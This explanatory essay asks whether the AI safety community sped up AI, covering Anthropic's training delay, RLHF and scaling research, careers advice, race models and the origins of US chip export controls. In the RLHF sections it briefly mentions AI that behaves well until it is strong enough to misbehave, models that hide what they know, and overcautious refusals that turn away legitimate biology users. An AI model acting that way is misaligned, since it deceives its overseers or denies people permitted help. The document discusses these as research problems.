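Amodei went further on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving over a hundred more, and would delay again if the improvements were not ready. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research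 to make later models more capable. Amodei asked for a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, was unimpressed because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see training begin, and the company alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's share filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and new products had still come out on time. The blog accepts that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. A six-week delay is also short compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger.

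But the delay still matters. In its February policy, Anthropic reserved the right to carry on whenever its lead was too small, yet in the autumn it slowed a little without waiting for its rivals to do the same. If they use the six weeks to catch up, other boards will learn that slowing down means losing ground. If Anthropic loses nothing, Amodei's claim that a company can be cautious and still compete will have its first good test in years, provided outsiders can verify what the company did.

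That is the job of the embedded evaluators, and Anthropic says it has begun working with them. Mowshowitz called the pledge excellent when he reviewed the second essay, but he reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving the evaluators the same access as employees. He attributed this partly to the labs' need to protect their intellectual property, which is so valuable because they are racing.

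## Did safety research and safety-minded staff speed up AI?

Safety research and safety-minded staff almost certainly sped up AI, but nobody has measured by how much, and guesses differ enormously. Before Anthropic existed, several of its founders worked at OpenAI on research they saw as part of making AI safe. They trained language models to follow instructions and showed that larger models would be reliably better. OpenAI relied on both lines of research when it built ChatGPT.

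### Learning from people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It usually takes four steps:

1. A company trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The model can then continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
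3. The model produces several answers to each request, and people say which they prefer. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and puts the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)). An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time.
4. The company adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The reward model can score far more answers than people could ever read.

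In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and several colleagues used the last two steps to train programs to play Atari games and a simulated figure to do backflips. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to make a powerful AI behave was to have people rate its actions by their likely results, then train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people judge complicated actions badly and an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. But in 2017 most researchers thought human ratings were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in the problems that would come later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on its problems.

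Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, led a team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. He left at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT.

The original GPT-3 was awkward to use. People had to write a request as the start of a text that the answer would naturally continue, and the model soon began to repeat itself. OpenAI's later models, trained with human ratings, usually followed plain instructions. In November 2022 OpenAI released one on a free chat website, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

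### How much did RLHF matter?

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that it sped up progress over those years by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days.

Oliver Habryka thought this estimate was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He also pointed out that no other lab had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT except Anthropic, which largely consisted of the same people.

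Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free, easy to access and designed for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have done about as well by only training the model to imitate good conversations, which is step 2 without steps 3 and 4.

The best evidence comes from two models that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. It trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. One reader of Christiano's post, who used OpenAI's models most days, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. This supports Christiano's view that full RLHF added little. But 002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how a chatbot would have performed without them.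 The underlying model of 002 was also newer than the original GPT-3, which probably accounts for some of the first improvement.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, provided a second, cruder comparison in early 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and concluded that a chatbot without it was not fit to sell. Another reader replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways even 002 did not. Both arguments relied on guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

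Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion of new investment was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most spending on AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks.

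These estimates are informed guesses, and the highest is only a few months. Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, and Christiano agreed that this probably mattered more than the timing. In the 2013 race model, extra teams make every team more careless when nobody knows who is ahead, so the added companies may have done more damage than the lost time.

Christiano weighed this speed-up against what researchers had learned. They could now study real failures of a working method instead of arguing about hypothetical ones. He also thought that refusing to make AI do what people want would be a poor way to slow it down, and compared this to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against taxation. But he conceded that much of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work until models were about a hundred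 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else. This seems the strongest objection to his case, because it reduces the benefit without depending on any estimate of how much RLHF sped up AI.

### Scaling laws, GPT-2 and GPT-3

Christiano thought a better argument for harm was that people who cared about safety had helped train large language models at all. In 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made that argument at length. The critic followed eight people who had worked together at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. The post called them "moderate accelerationists", to distinguish them from people who want AI to arrive as fast as possible. The critic presented the post as a one-sided case and took much of its evidence from Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

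By Hao's account, Amodei became interested in large models partly because of RLHF. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and OpenAI's first GPT was too weak for that. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built it, and they produced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns).

Amodei's researchers also found that a model's performance improved predictably with its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used. These "scaling laws" let a company estimate how much a larger budget would improve its models. Jared Kaplan, Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who all later co-founded Anthropic, published them with several colleagues in January 2020.

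GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when doctoral students at the best American universities considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that it had time to work on safety while it was ahead. Altman agreed, but in June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Amodei's group had sped up the technology but lost the delay in release that had been their reason for scaling up so fast.

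The critic's best-documented claim is that this work brought in Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft to oppose investing. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an improved GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the $1 billion deal to go through. Without that money OpenAI might not have been able to train GPT-3. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the critic's facts were wrong, without saying which, and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company.

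The claim that GPT-3 spurred OpenAI's rivals to act is partly right. GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models, though Irving, by then at DeepMind, had already circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI in favour of scaling them up. But by Hao's account, the leaders of Google and Meta and the big Chinese companies did not commit to language models until ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly two years after Amodei's group had left. The group contributed much of what made ChatGPT possible, but other people decided to release it.

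The critic also guessed that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The estimate of a few years isn't based on a calculation, and it concerns the date of a chatbot, so it can't be compared directly with Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for AGI. Amodei's circle also did not work alone. The critic acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that Radford led it with Amodei. Christiano points out that researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on, and that Radford's method of training it on raw text had no connection with safety.

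Some defenders argue that early scaling made AI progress less abrupt. If labs had kept training small models while chips improved, somebody could later have jumped straight to a very large one, with no time to study the sizes in between. Researchers call the unused computing capacity a hardware overhang. Christiano guesses that reducing it did more good than all the extra safety work the community could have done with a slower start. The critic answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to build more, so early scaling does not simply use up spare capacity.

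The overhang argument is probably a better defence of GPT-2 than of anything a lab does now. In 2019 demand for GPUs came largely from gamers and cryptocurrency miners, so one lab's purchases hardly affected supply. Since ChatGPT, AI companies' own orders have driven production.

### Sending people to the labs

Until 2024, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, was fairly encouraging about jobs at AI labs. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which it published in June 2023, called them an important option and said that "many roles" had high potential to reduce the risks, but warned that some could do substantial harm. *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, published the next spring, still said that "many" had this potential.

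That August, 80,000 Hours substantially rewrote the review and changed this to "some". Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies. The rewritten review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), mentions the safety-focused employees who resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024 and the agreements OpenAI had used to stop former staff from criticising it.

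The new review says that the "overwhelming majority" of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI. It advises against work that mainly has this effect, with some exceptions, but still recommends many jobs in safety research, information security and safety policy. It also rejects the argument that someone else would have taken the job. The labs' high pay and quick hiring suggest that they are short of talent, so each good recruit increases what they can do. If that is right, it applies equally to people who followed the earlier, more favorable advice.

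The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that 80,000 Hours was still recommending Anthropic to engineers in 2025. A reader pointed out that its job board listed only Anthropic jobs with some connection to safety, and the critic admitted leaving this out. But the same reader thought some of these jobs, such as fine-tuning models to behave better, could reduce risk only by making Anthropic more powerful. The critic added that Anthropic could move people who joined for safety work onto its products. The two kinds of work also mix easily. Irving went to OpenAI to work on RLHF and on having AIs debate each other before a human judge, and along the way his team had to build much of the machinery for training large language models.

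Nobody seems to have counted how many people joined labs because of such advice. If a typical recruit brought AGI forward by half a day, two hundred would bring it forward by a little over three months. The half-day is only an illustration, and the total would be smaller than the sum because people who work on the same problem at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

Another reader defended safety-minded recruits, arguing that keeping them away would delay AI only slightly and leave the labs to people who care less about the danger. This is a serious argument if employees can change what a lab does. But 80,000 Hours itself says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, and the resignations at OpenAI suggest that employees' influence is limited.

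### Does safety work make AI easier to sell?

80,000 Hours argues that research on making AI do what people want also makes it more useful, so more people adopt it and build on it. It gives the example of RLHF, which it says has "arguably sped up the field". It offers no figures, and no lab seems to have published an estimate of how much of its revenue depends on safety research.

The argument is convincing for research that makes a model follow instructions, tell the truth and stay polite, because customers want all of these. It doesn't apply to every precaution. Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Mythos, and a company whose model refuses questions about dangerous viruses loses some legitimate customers in biology.

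In early 2023, Christiano thought RLHF still contributed little to the labs' revenue. He expected it to matter more over time and companies to become more likely to develop it themselves. If he was right, safety researchers add less to sales as the techniques become more valuable, because product teams would do the work anyway. Some in the community conclude that they should leave RLHF to those teams and study the problems it won't solve.

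Christiano's list of worthwhile problems includes getting correct answers where human judges can't easily check them, and finding cases where a model has information it doesn't report. Work on these problems may soon become commercially valuable. A company that wants to leave an AI working alone for days needs it to be honest when nobody is checking, and would pay a lot for that.

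## Would the labs have raced without the AI risk community?

Without the AI risk community, several companies would almost certainly still have ended up competing to build AGI, but they would probably have started later. In a 2026 LessWrong exchange on *williamkiely's shortform*, William Kiely argued that the competition would almost certainly have happened anyway. The exchange began with a passage about the 2015 meeting at SpaceX, where DeepMind's founders hoped to win Musk over, but he went on to start a rival. One reader commented that it was as if the AI safety community had created OpenAI. Another said the community really had created it, because Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference had led directly to Musk's decision.

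Kiely at first voted against the comment, because influencing a founder is not the same as creating his company. He changed his mind when he considered that Musk had funded the community and that Tegmark had praised OpenAI in *Life 3.0*. But he then argued that a company like OpenAI "probably would have been created at some point regardless", because AI was always going to be important and a market economy would eventually produce several firms competing to build it. He thought each firm would also have found a flattering reason to compete, such as saving the world from a monopolist.

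His point about reasons fits the record of OpenAI's founders, who used the same argument against Google and then against each other. People with money and ambition can usually find a justification. But "at some point" could mean 2016 or 2026, and the difference matters a great deal to people who wanted more time for safety research.

### Who was ready to pay for it

The case that the labs would have raced anyway begins with the 2012 auction for Geoffrey Hinton's team and the large research groups that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had before OpenAI existed. There is little sign that the companies built these groups because of anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote. In an interview on Versolexis, Hassabis estimated that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. That may be generous, since he runs the lab Google made by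 merging Brain and DeepMind. The AI risk community helped DeepMind get started, but Google would have had most of the ingredients without DeepMind.

Falling chip prices alone would not have produced GPT-3 in or near 2020, though people often argue that they would soon have let somebody afford a large model. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a university group with ten chips would need ten doublings, or 25 years, before its budget bought the equivalent of the ten thousand chips Amodei wanted for GPT-3. A rich company had to decide to spend the money, so inevitability depends on whether one would have made that decision without OpenAI.

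For several years no lab raced to build AGI. The big companies were funding deep learning instead, and before 2015 very few investors would back AGI. Hassabis recalled in June 2026 that people were "quite confused" by DeepMind's founding plan (Stanford GSB, 2026). In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he said he was amazed at how long everyone else took to see what was coming. Founders tend to remember themselves as early, but his trouble raising money in 2010 supports his account.

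People disagreed for longer still about whether large language models were worth betting on, even inside Microsoft and OpenAI. Google published the transformer in 2017, but its co-founder Sergey Brin later said of its work on the transformer, "We for sure messed up in that we underinvested" (*Google Origins and AI Futures*, a 2025 talk at Stanford).

Long delays of this kind are common. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed what the mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If penicillin took that long despite such strong demand, the commercial value of chatbots is weak evidence of when someone would have built a good one.

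### Google before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on timing comes from Google, which already had a chatbot when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a conference in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that he said the chatbot still had many problems and would have been risky to release.

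Pichai had an obvious interest in making Google look close behind. He had been saying much the same since early 2023, when he told investors on an earnings call that Google had been preparing "since early last year" (91mobiles, *How Google plans to take on ChatGPT*). Google reported weak sales on that call, which gave him more reason to reassure them.

Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes Brin as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and that "OpenAI ran with it". Google had a search business and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI had much less to lose.

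Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out, and Pichai moved several teams onto AI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. The Decoder, citing reports in Bloomberg and the New York Times, describes a plan to put generative AI into every major Google service with more than a billion users within months, and to launch more than 20 AI products in 2023. Google released a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release (Fortune, 2023). Later that year it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which Fortune (2026) attributes to competition from ChatGPT and others.

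Pichai is right that Google already had the technology, since nobody could have built a large language model and a product around it from nothing in ten weeks. The speed of the launch also suggests that Google had held back mostly out of caution, and that it became less cautious once a rival had gone first. Pichai said he was excited when ChatGPT launched, because he "knew the window had shifted". The 2013 race model predicts much the same loss of caution when a leader's margin shrinks.

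Pichai's "few months" also applies only to a world in which OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI would still have published GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepMind had already put more effort into language models because of it. Without the AI risk community, there might have been no OpenAI and no GPT-3. Google's researchers had been working on chatbots before GPT-3, so they might have produced something like ChatGPT anyway, but Google would have been under less pressure to train very large models and might not have had one nearly ready in 2022. In that case, the gap would have been longer than a few months.

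### Careful labs now or careless ones later

In a 2022 essay published before ChatGPT, Scott Alexander asked why people who feared AI were not campaigning against the companies building it. He compared this to people from Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". He observed that people worried about safety had started the best AI companies, and he admitted that he couldn't fully explain OpenAI, whose creation had probably started a race.

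But he thought a campaign against the labs would backfire. It would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and let companies such as Facebook, which cared less about safety, take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer that OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He said he had made up the dates, and that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might look different.

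The answer depends on how much each extra year of safety research lowers the risk. Suppose that in any given year, Facebook's superintelligence would be 10 percentage points more likely than OpenAI's to cause a disaster. Waiting four years for Facebook is then better if each year of research lowers the risk from either company by more than 2.5 points. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little until the last few years before superintelligence would choose OpenAI in 2040, while someone who thinks the field is improving quickly would choose to wait.

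Alexander was right that the labs with a safety culture would work with the community on shared rules. He knew of a team that was trying to agree with them on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, and within two years most large labs had published safety frameworks. He was also right that some rivals took the danger less seriously. When the heads of the major labs signed a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, did not join them.

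His example wrongly assumes that OpenAI could finish in 2040 without changing when Facebook would finish. OpenAI's product made Google hurry within weeks, and investors poured money into OpenAI's other competitors. A careful leader can speed up everyone else, and then the choice is no longer between an earlier careful lab and a later careless one. The careful labs also raced each other, which he hardly considered in his essay.

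### Assuming that nobody can stop

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, partly as a reply to Alexander. She had found that people who feared AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down with little thought. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which she considered at least as ambitious as persuading people to wait. She wrote that if they had judged the technical problem by the same standard, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

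She thought that one cause was the assumption that AI must be an arms race, and she used a small game to show why it might not be. Building costs 1. If only one side builds and the AI behaves, that side takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10. Each side's expected result is then:

| | The other side waits | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
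| You build | −1 | −6 |

As in the earlier example of Washington and Beijing, each side does best by doing whatever the other does. More generally, if d is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, which is better than waiting only if d is below 45%. Building when the other side also builds is worth −1 − 10d, which is better than the loss of 10 from waiting only if d is below 90%. So below 45% both sides race regardless of what the other does, above 90% neither does, and in between each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

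People who take the race for granted therefore assume either that the danger is fairly low or that the other side is certain to build AI. People who think the danger is high need strong evidence for the second assumption, because anyone who simply assumes it, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk, sees no point in trying to stop the race.

Grace also challenged the idea that a careful lab must try to win. In one of her models, the careful side should put everything into safety, even though its rival spends nothing on it and its own chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. This is because half of its safety work also protects the rival. She invented the numbers, and the result depends heavily on how much safety work the rival will actually use. Labs did copy RLHF and safety frameworks from each other, though both helped them sell AI or reassure governments.

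Her boldest guess, that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would bring a decent slowdown, has held up less well. She said she didn't have much evidence for it. In May 2023 most of those leaders signed the statement on extinction, and none of them slowed down. Hassabis signed it but had refused to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause. In a passage of Mallaby's biography that Kiely posted, Hassabis asks who would have stopped apart from the people who signed the letter. Leaders who accept the danger will still race if each expects the others to carry on, as in the middle range of her game.

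Slowing down did become respectable, as she had hoped. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for it, though so far their companies have slowed by only weeks.

### What a year is worth

Even if the race was coming anyway, Grace gives several reasons why it would matter if the community brought it forward by a year. With an extra year, safety researchers and policymakers would have longer to work, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion could shift, since it can change very quickly, as it did when Covid arrived in early 2020. People may also be able to use that year to gain another.

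An extra year before AGI could add a lot of safety research because the field is young and growing. If the amount done each year doubles every two years, that extra year increases the total ever done by about 41%. The real gain is probably smaller, because AI progress itself attracts many people to the field. Without ChatGPT, there would have been more time before AGI but fewer safety researchers each year.

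Hassabis offers a stronger objection. He told Mallaby that chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so when it ended a gifted programmer might have the computing power of a data centre at home. The race would then involve "random actors" instead of a few labs whose leaders all know each other. This is a good argument against a long ban that doesn't restrict chipmaking. It is a much weaker argument against starting a year or two later, which would have left AGI research in the hands of much the same large companies.

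Any figure for the community's effect on timing is a judgement. Without the community, the investment boom that followed ChatGPT would probably have come one to three years later. A shorter delay is hard to believe, since even Pichai's figure of a few months assumed OpenAI's earlier work. A longer one is also unlikely, because several rich companies had the researchers and Google was already preparing a chatbot. But a later boom would have made up some of the lost time because it could have used cheaper chips and more published research. If it made up between a third and two-thirds of the delay, the community brought AGI forward by four months to two years, with a middle estimate of about one year.

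Christiano and Habryka's estimates of one to 16 weeks are lower mainly because they covered only the release of ChatGPT and took the existence of OpenAI and its models as given. Better evidence about Google's plans before 2020 could change the range a lot. If its managers were already willing to pay for a model as large as GPT-3, the true figure is probably close to four months.

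## How did AI risk concerns reach US chip controls?

The AI risk community reached chip policy mainly through CSET, a Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. From 2020, CSET staff argued that the United States should use its hold on the chip industry against China. In 2021 several of them joined the Biden White House, where they helped write the export controls of October 2022. Few people dispute this, but critics and defenders disagree about how much fear of AI motivated the controls and what the White House would have done without the CSET staff.

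### Why chips?

Training a large model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who worked at CSET, called these the AI triad, and Davis, in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, connects the triad with the theory CSET's people used to promote the controls. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across borders over the internet, but chips are physical objects, and only a few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC uses. A government with influence over these three companies has some influence over almost everyone who wants to train a large model.

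Compute is also easy to count. The number of chips a developer needs is the number of calculations in the training run divided by what one chip can do in the time available. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^25 calculations and each chip performs 10^14 useful ones a second. In 90 days one chip does about 7.8 × 10^20, so the developer needs roughly 26,000 chips. At $10,000 each, they cost about $260 million. A purchase of that size is hard to hide. A developer who can only buy chips one-fifth as fast needs 130,000 chips or five times as long. Limiting chip speed therefore makes a large model slower and more expensive to train, but not impossible.

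Compute governance means steering AI by controlling or tracking the supply of computing power. It appealed to people who feared AI because it seemed to offer a way to act before a dangerous system existed, without judging whether a particular program was dangerous.

### How the target became China

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology industry, traces the idea of chip controls to AI safety circles. He mentions Nick Bostrom's early papers on openness in AI and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that identified compute as a key factor and was co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In Triolo's account, the concern in 2021 and 2022 was at first that anyone might misuse advanced AI. It then narrowed to the concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse it or reach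 AGI first and gain a lasting advantage.

He probably dates the change too late. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn, a former assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Bostrom's institute, wrote a CSET brief on export controls for AI that argued for tighter controls on chip technology. His CSET colleague Saif Khan argued for the same in several papers, including one they wrote together, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. So by 2020 at least two people, one of them from the core of the AI risk community, were already working on a version of the idea aimed at China.

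The law made China easier to restrict than American companies. The Commerce Department can refuse a licence to export a chip, but it has no similar power over a chip that an American company buys for its own data centre. Anyone who wanted to limit compute quickly had to start with exports. Politics also favoured measures aimed at China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some in the AI risk community suspect that colleagues who moved to Washington became more hawkish because other views put them at a disadvantage there.

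The government's rules for American companies were much milder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Politico reported that researchers at RAND, the policy institute Matheny had by then joined, were key influences on the order's requirements, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. The restrictions on China, which leave American labs free to race, have lasted longer, though Trump has loosened them.

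### Matheny and the money

Jason Matheny connects almost every part of this history. He worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and has said that scientists and governments neglect the topic of human survival. The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* also lists jobs at the World Bank and Princeton, and his time as director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. While running CSET, he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to study how AI could strengthen national security.

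When Open Philanthropy explained its founding grant to CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it complained that national-security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It counted arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes among the possible dangers of AI, and wrote that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse." It did not present the grant as support for a contest with China.

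Open Philanthropy then listed the grant's risks. The field might be too young for good advice, CSET might draw regulators in too early, and Matheny might leave. Open Philanthropy did not mention that CSET's advice might feed an arms race. Its case for the OpenAI grant two years earlier had a similar gap. The omission is stranger here because it had just described the danger clearly. It seems to have trusted that people who cared about safety would give advice that reflected that concern.

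One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff for important government jobs, and it succeeded very quickly. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had said that it would need to reconsider its support if he left, but that August it gave CSET another $38.9 million, bringing its grants to about $102 million. The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* quotes Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, calling the latest round "a huge tangible validation" of CSET's hard work and policy results. Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered and been satisfied with CSET's work. The export controls were already in preparation by then, though Open Philanthropy may not have known that.

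Matheny moved to RAND in 2022, and Open Philanthropy then funded his work there. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which he used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the next gift, $10.5 million that October, and its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million for RAND's technology and security centre. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, a notice from Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, records another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a new centre on China. RAND is much larger than CSET and gets most of its money from government contracts, so these gifts gave Open Philanthropy less influence there than at CSET. But it let Matheny decide how to spend them, which shows how much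 of its strategy depended on his judgement.

### What they asked for

In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support "multilateral export controls" on the equipment that makes advanced chips. Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021, and wanted democracies to lead in advanced chips so that the chips would be "used for good". In the same testimony he asked the government to look for ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom. Davis finds this paradoxical, though a government can negotiate about safety while it restricts exports, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But Khan didn't explain in his testimony why Beijing would cooperate while it was losing access to the machines.

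The commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, published its final report of about 750 pages in the same month. Chris McGuire, who led some of the commission's research, later joined the White House. The commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, tighten controls on the equipment for making them, and increase the Pentagon's spending on AI fivefold. Much of the report was ordinary national-security planning, and a commission without Matheny might well have written most of it.

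These proposals focused on chipmaking machines. The goal was to keep China buying chips from abroad, so that the United States and its allies could still cut off its supply. CSET's staff also discussed controls on chips themselves, but the ban on selling AI chips to all of China went further than the best-known proposals.

### Writing the rules

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives a detailed account based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Khan, McGuire and the strategist Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, had joined the National Security Council or the White House science office. During the transition to the Biden administration, officials had already told the group to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them.

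They then extended the plan to AI chips, using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made anywhere if American technology helped make them. Without it, a Taiwanese factory could have kept making advanced chips for Chinese buyers. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan reportedly asked why they would not do to Russia what they planned to do to China. The United States used the rule against Russia two months later, after the invasion of Ukraine.

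Biden approved the China controls by early 2022. Matheny left that June, after the decision but before the announcement. In August Beijing fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, though the plan was already well advanced. That month the government told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The news became public on 1 September, and the administration faced weeks of criticism over a policy it had only partly explained, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

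On 16 September Sullivan said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay "a couple of generations ahead", as it had previously aimed to do. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said. The White House had gone well beyond the two-generation lead the commission had asked for, and had adopted something close to the single-minded pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned against in 2019.

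The rules followed on 7 October. The full text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), fills thirty pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It has four main parts:

1. Companies need a licence to send China AI chips above a set level of performance, or computers that contain them, and officials start from the presumption that they will refuse.
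2. They also need one to send China equipment for making advanced chips.
3. Americans need a licence to help certain Chinese factories to develop or make advanced chips.
4. Foreign companies must obey the restrictions on advanced chips if they rely on American technology to make them.

The text also covers items for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put the equipment restrictions into effect immediately and the limits on Americans' work five days later. The chip restrictions took effect later that month.

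The official reasons for the controls were military. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce some advanced chips with military uses. The rule's background section mentions the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, the analysis of battlefield effects, and surveillance of citizens. The official reasons involve AI because it makes supercomputers more useful to armies and police, not because an AI might escape its makers' control.

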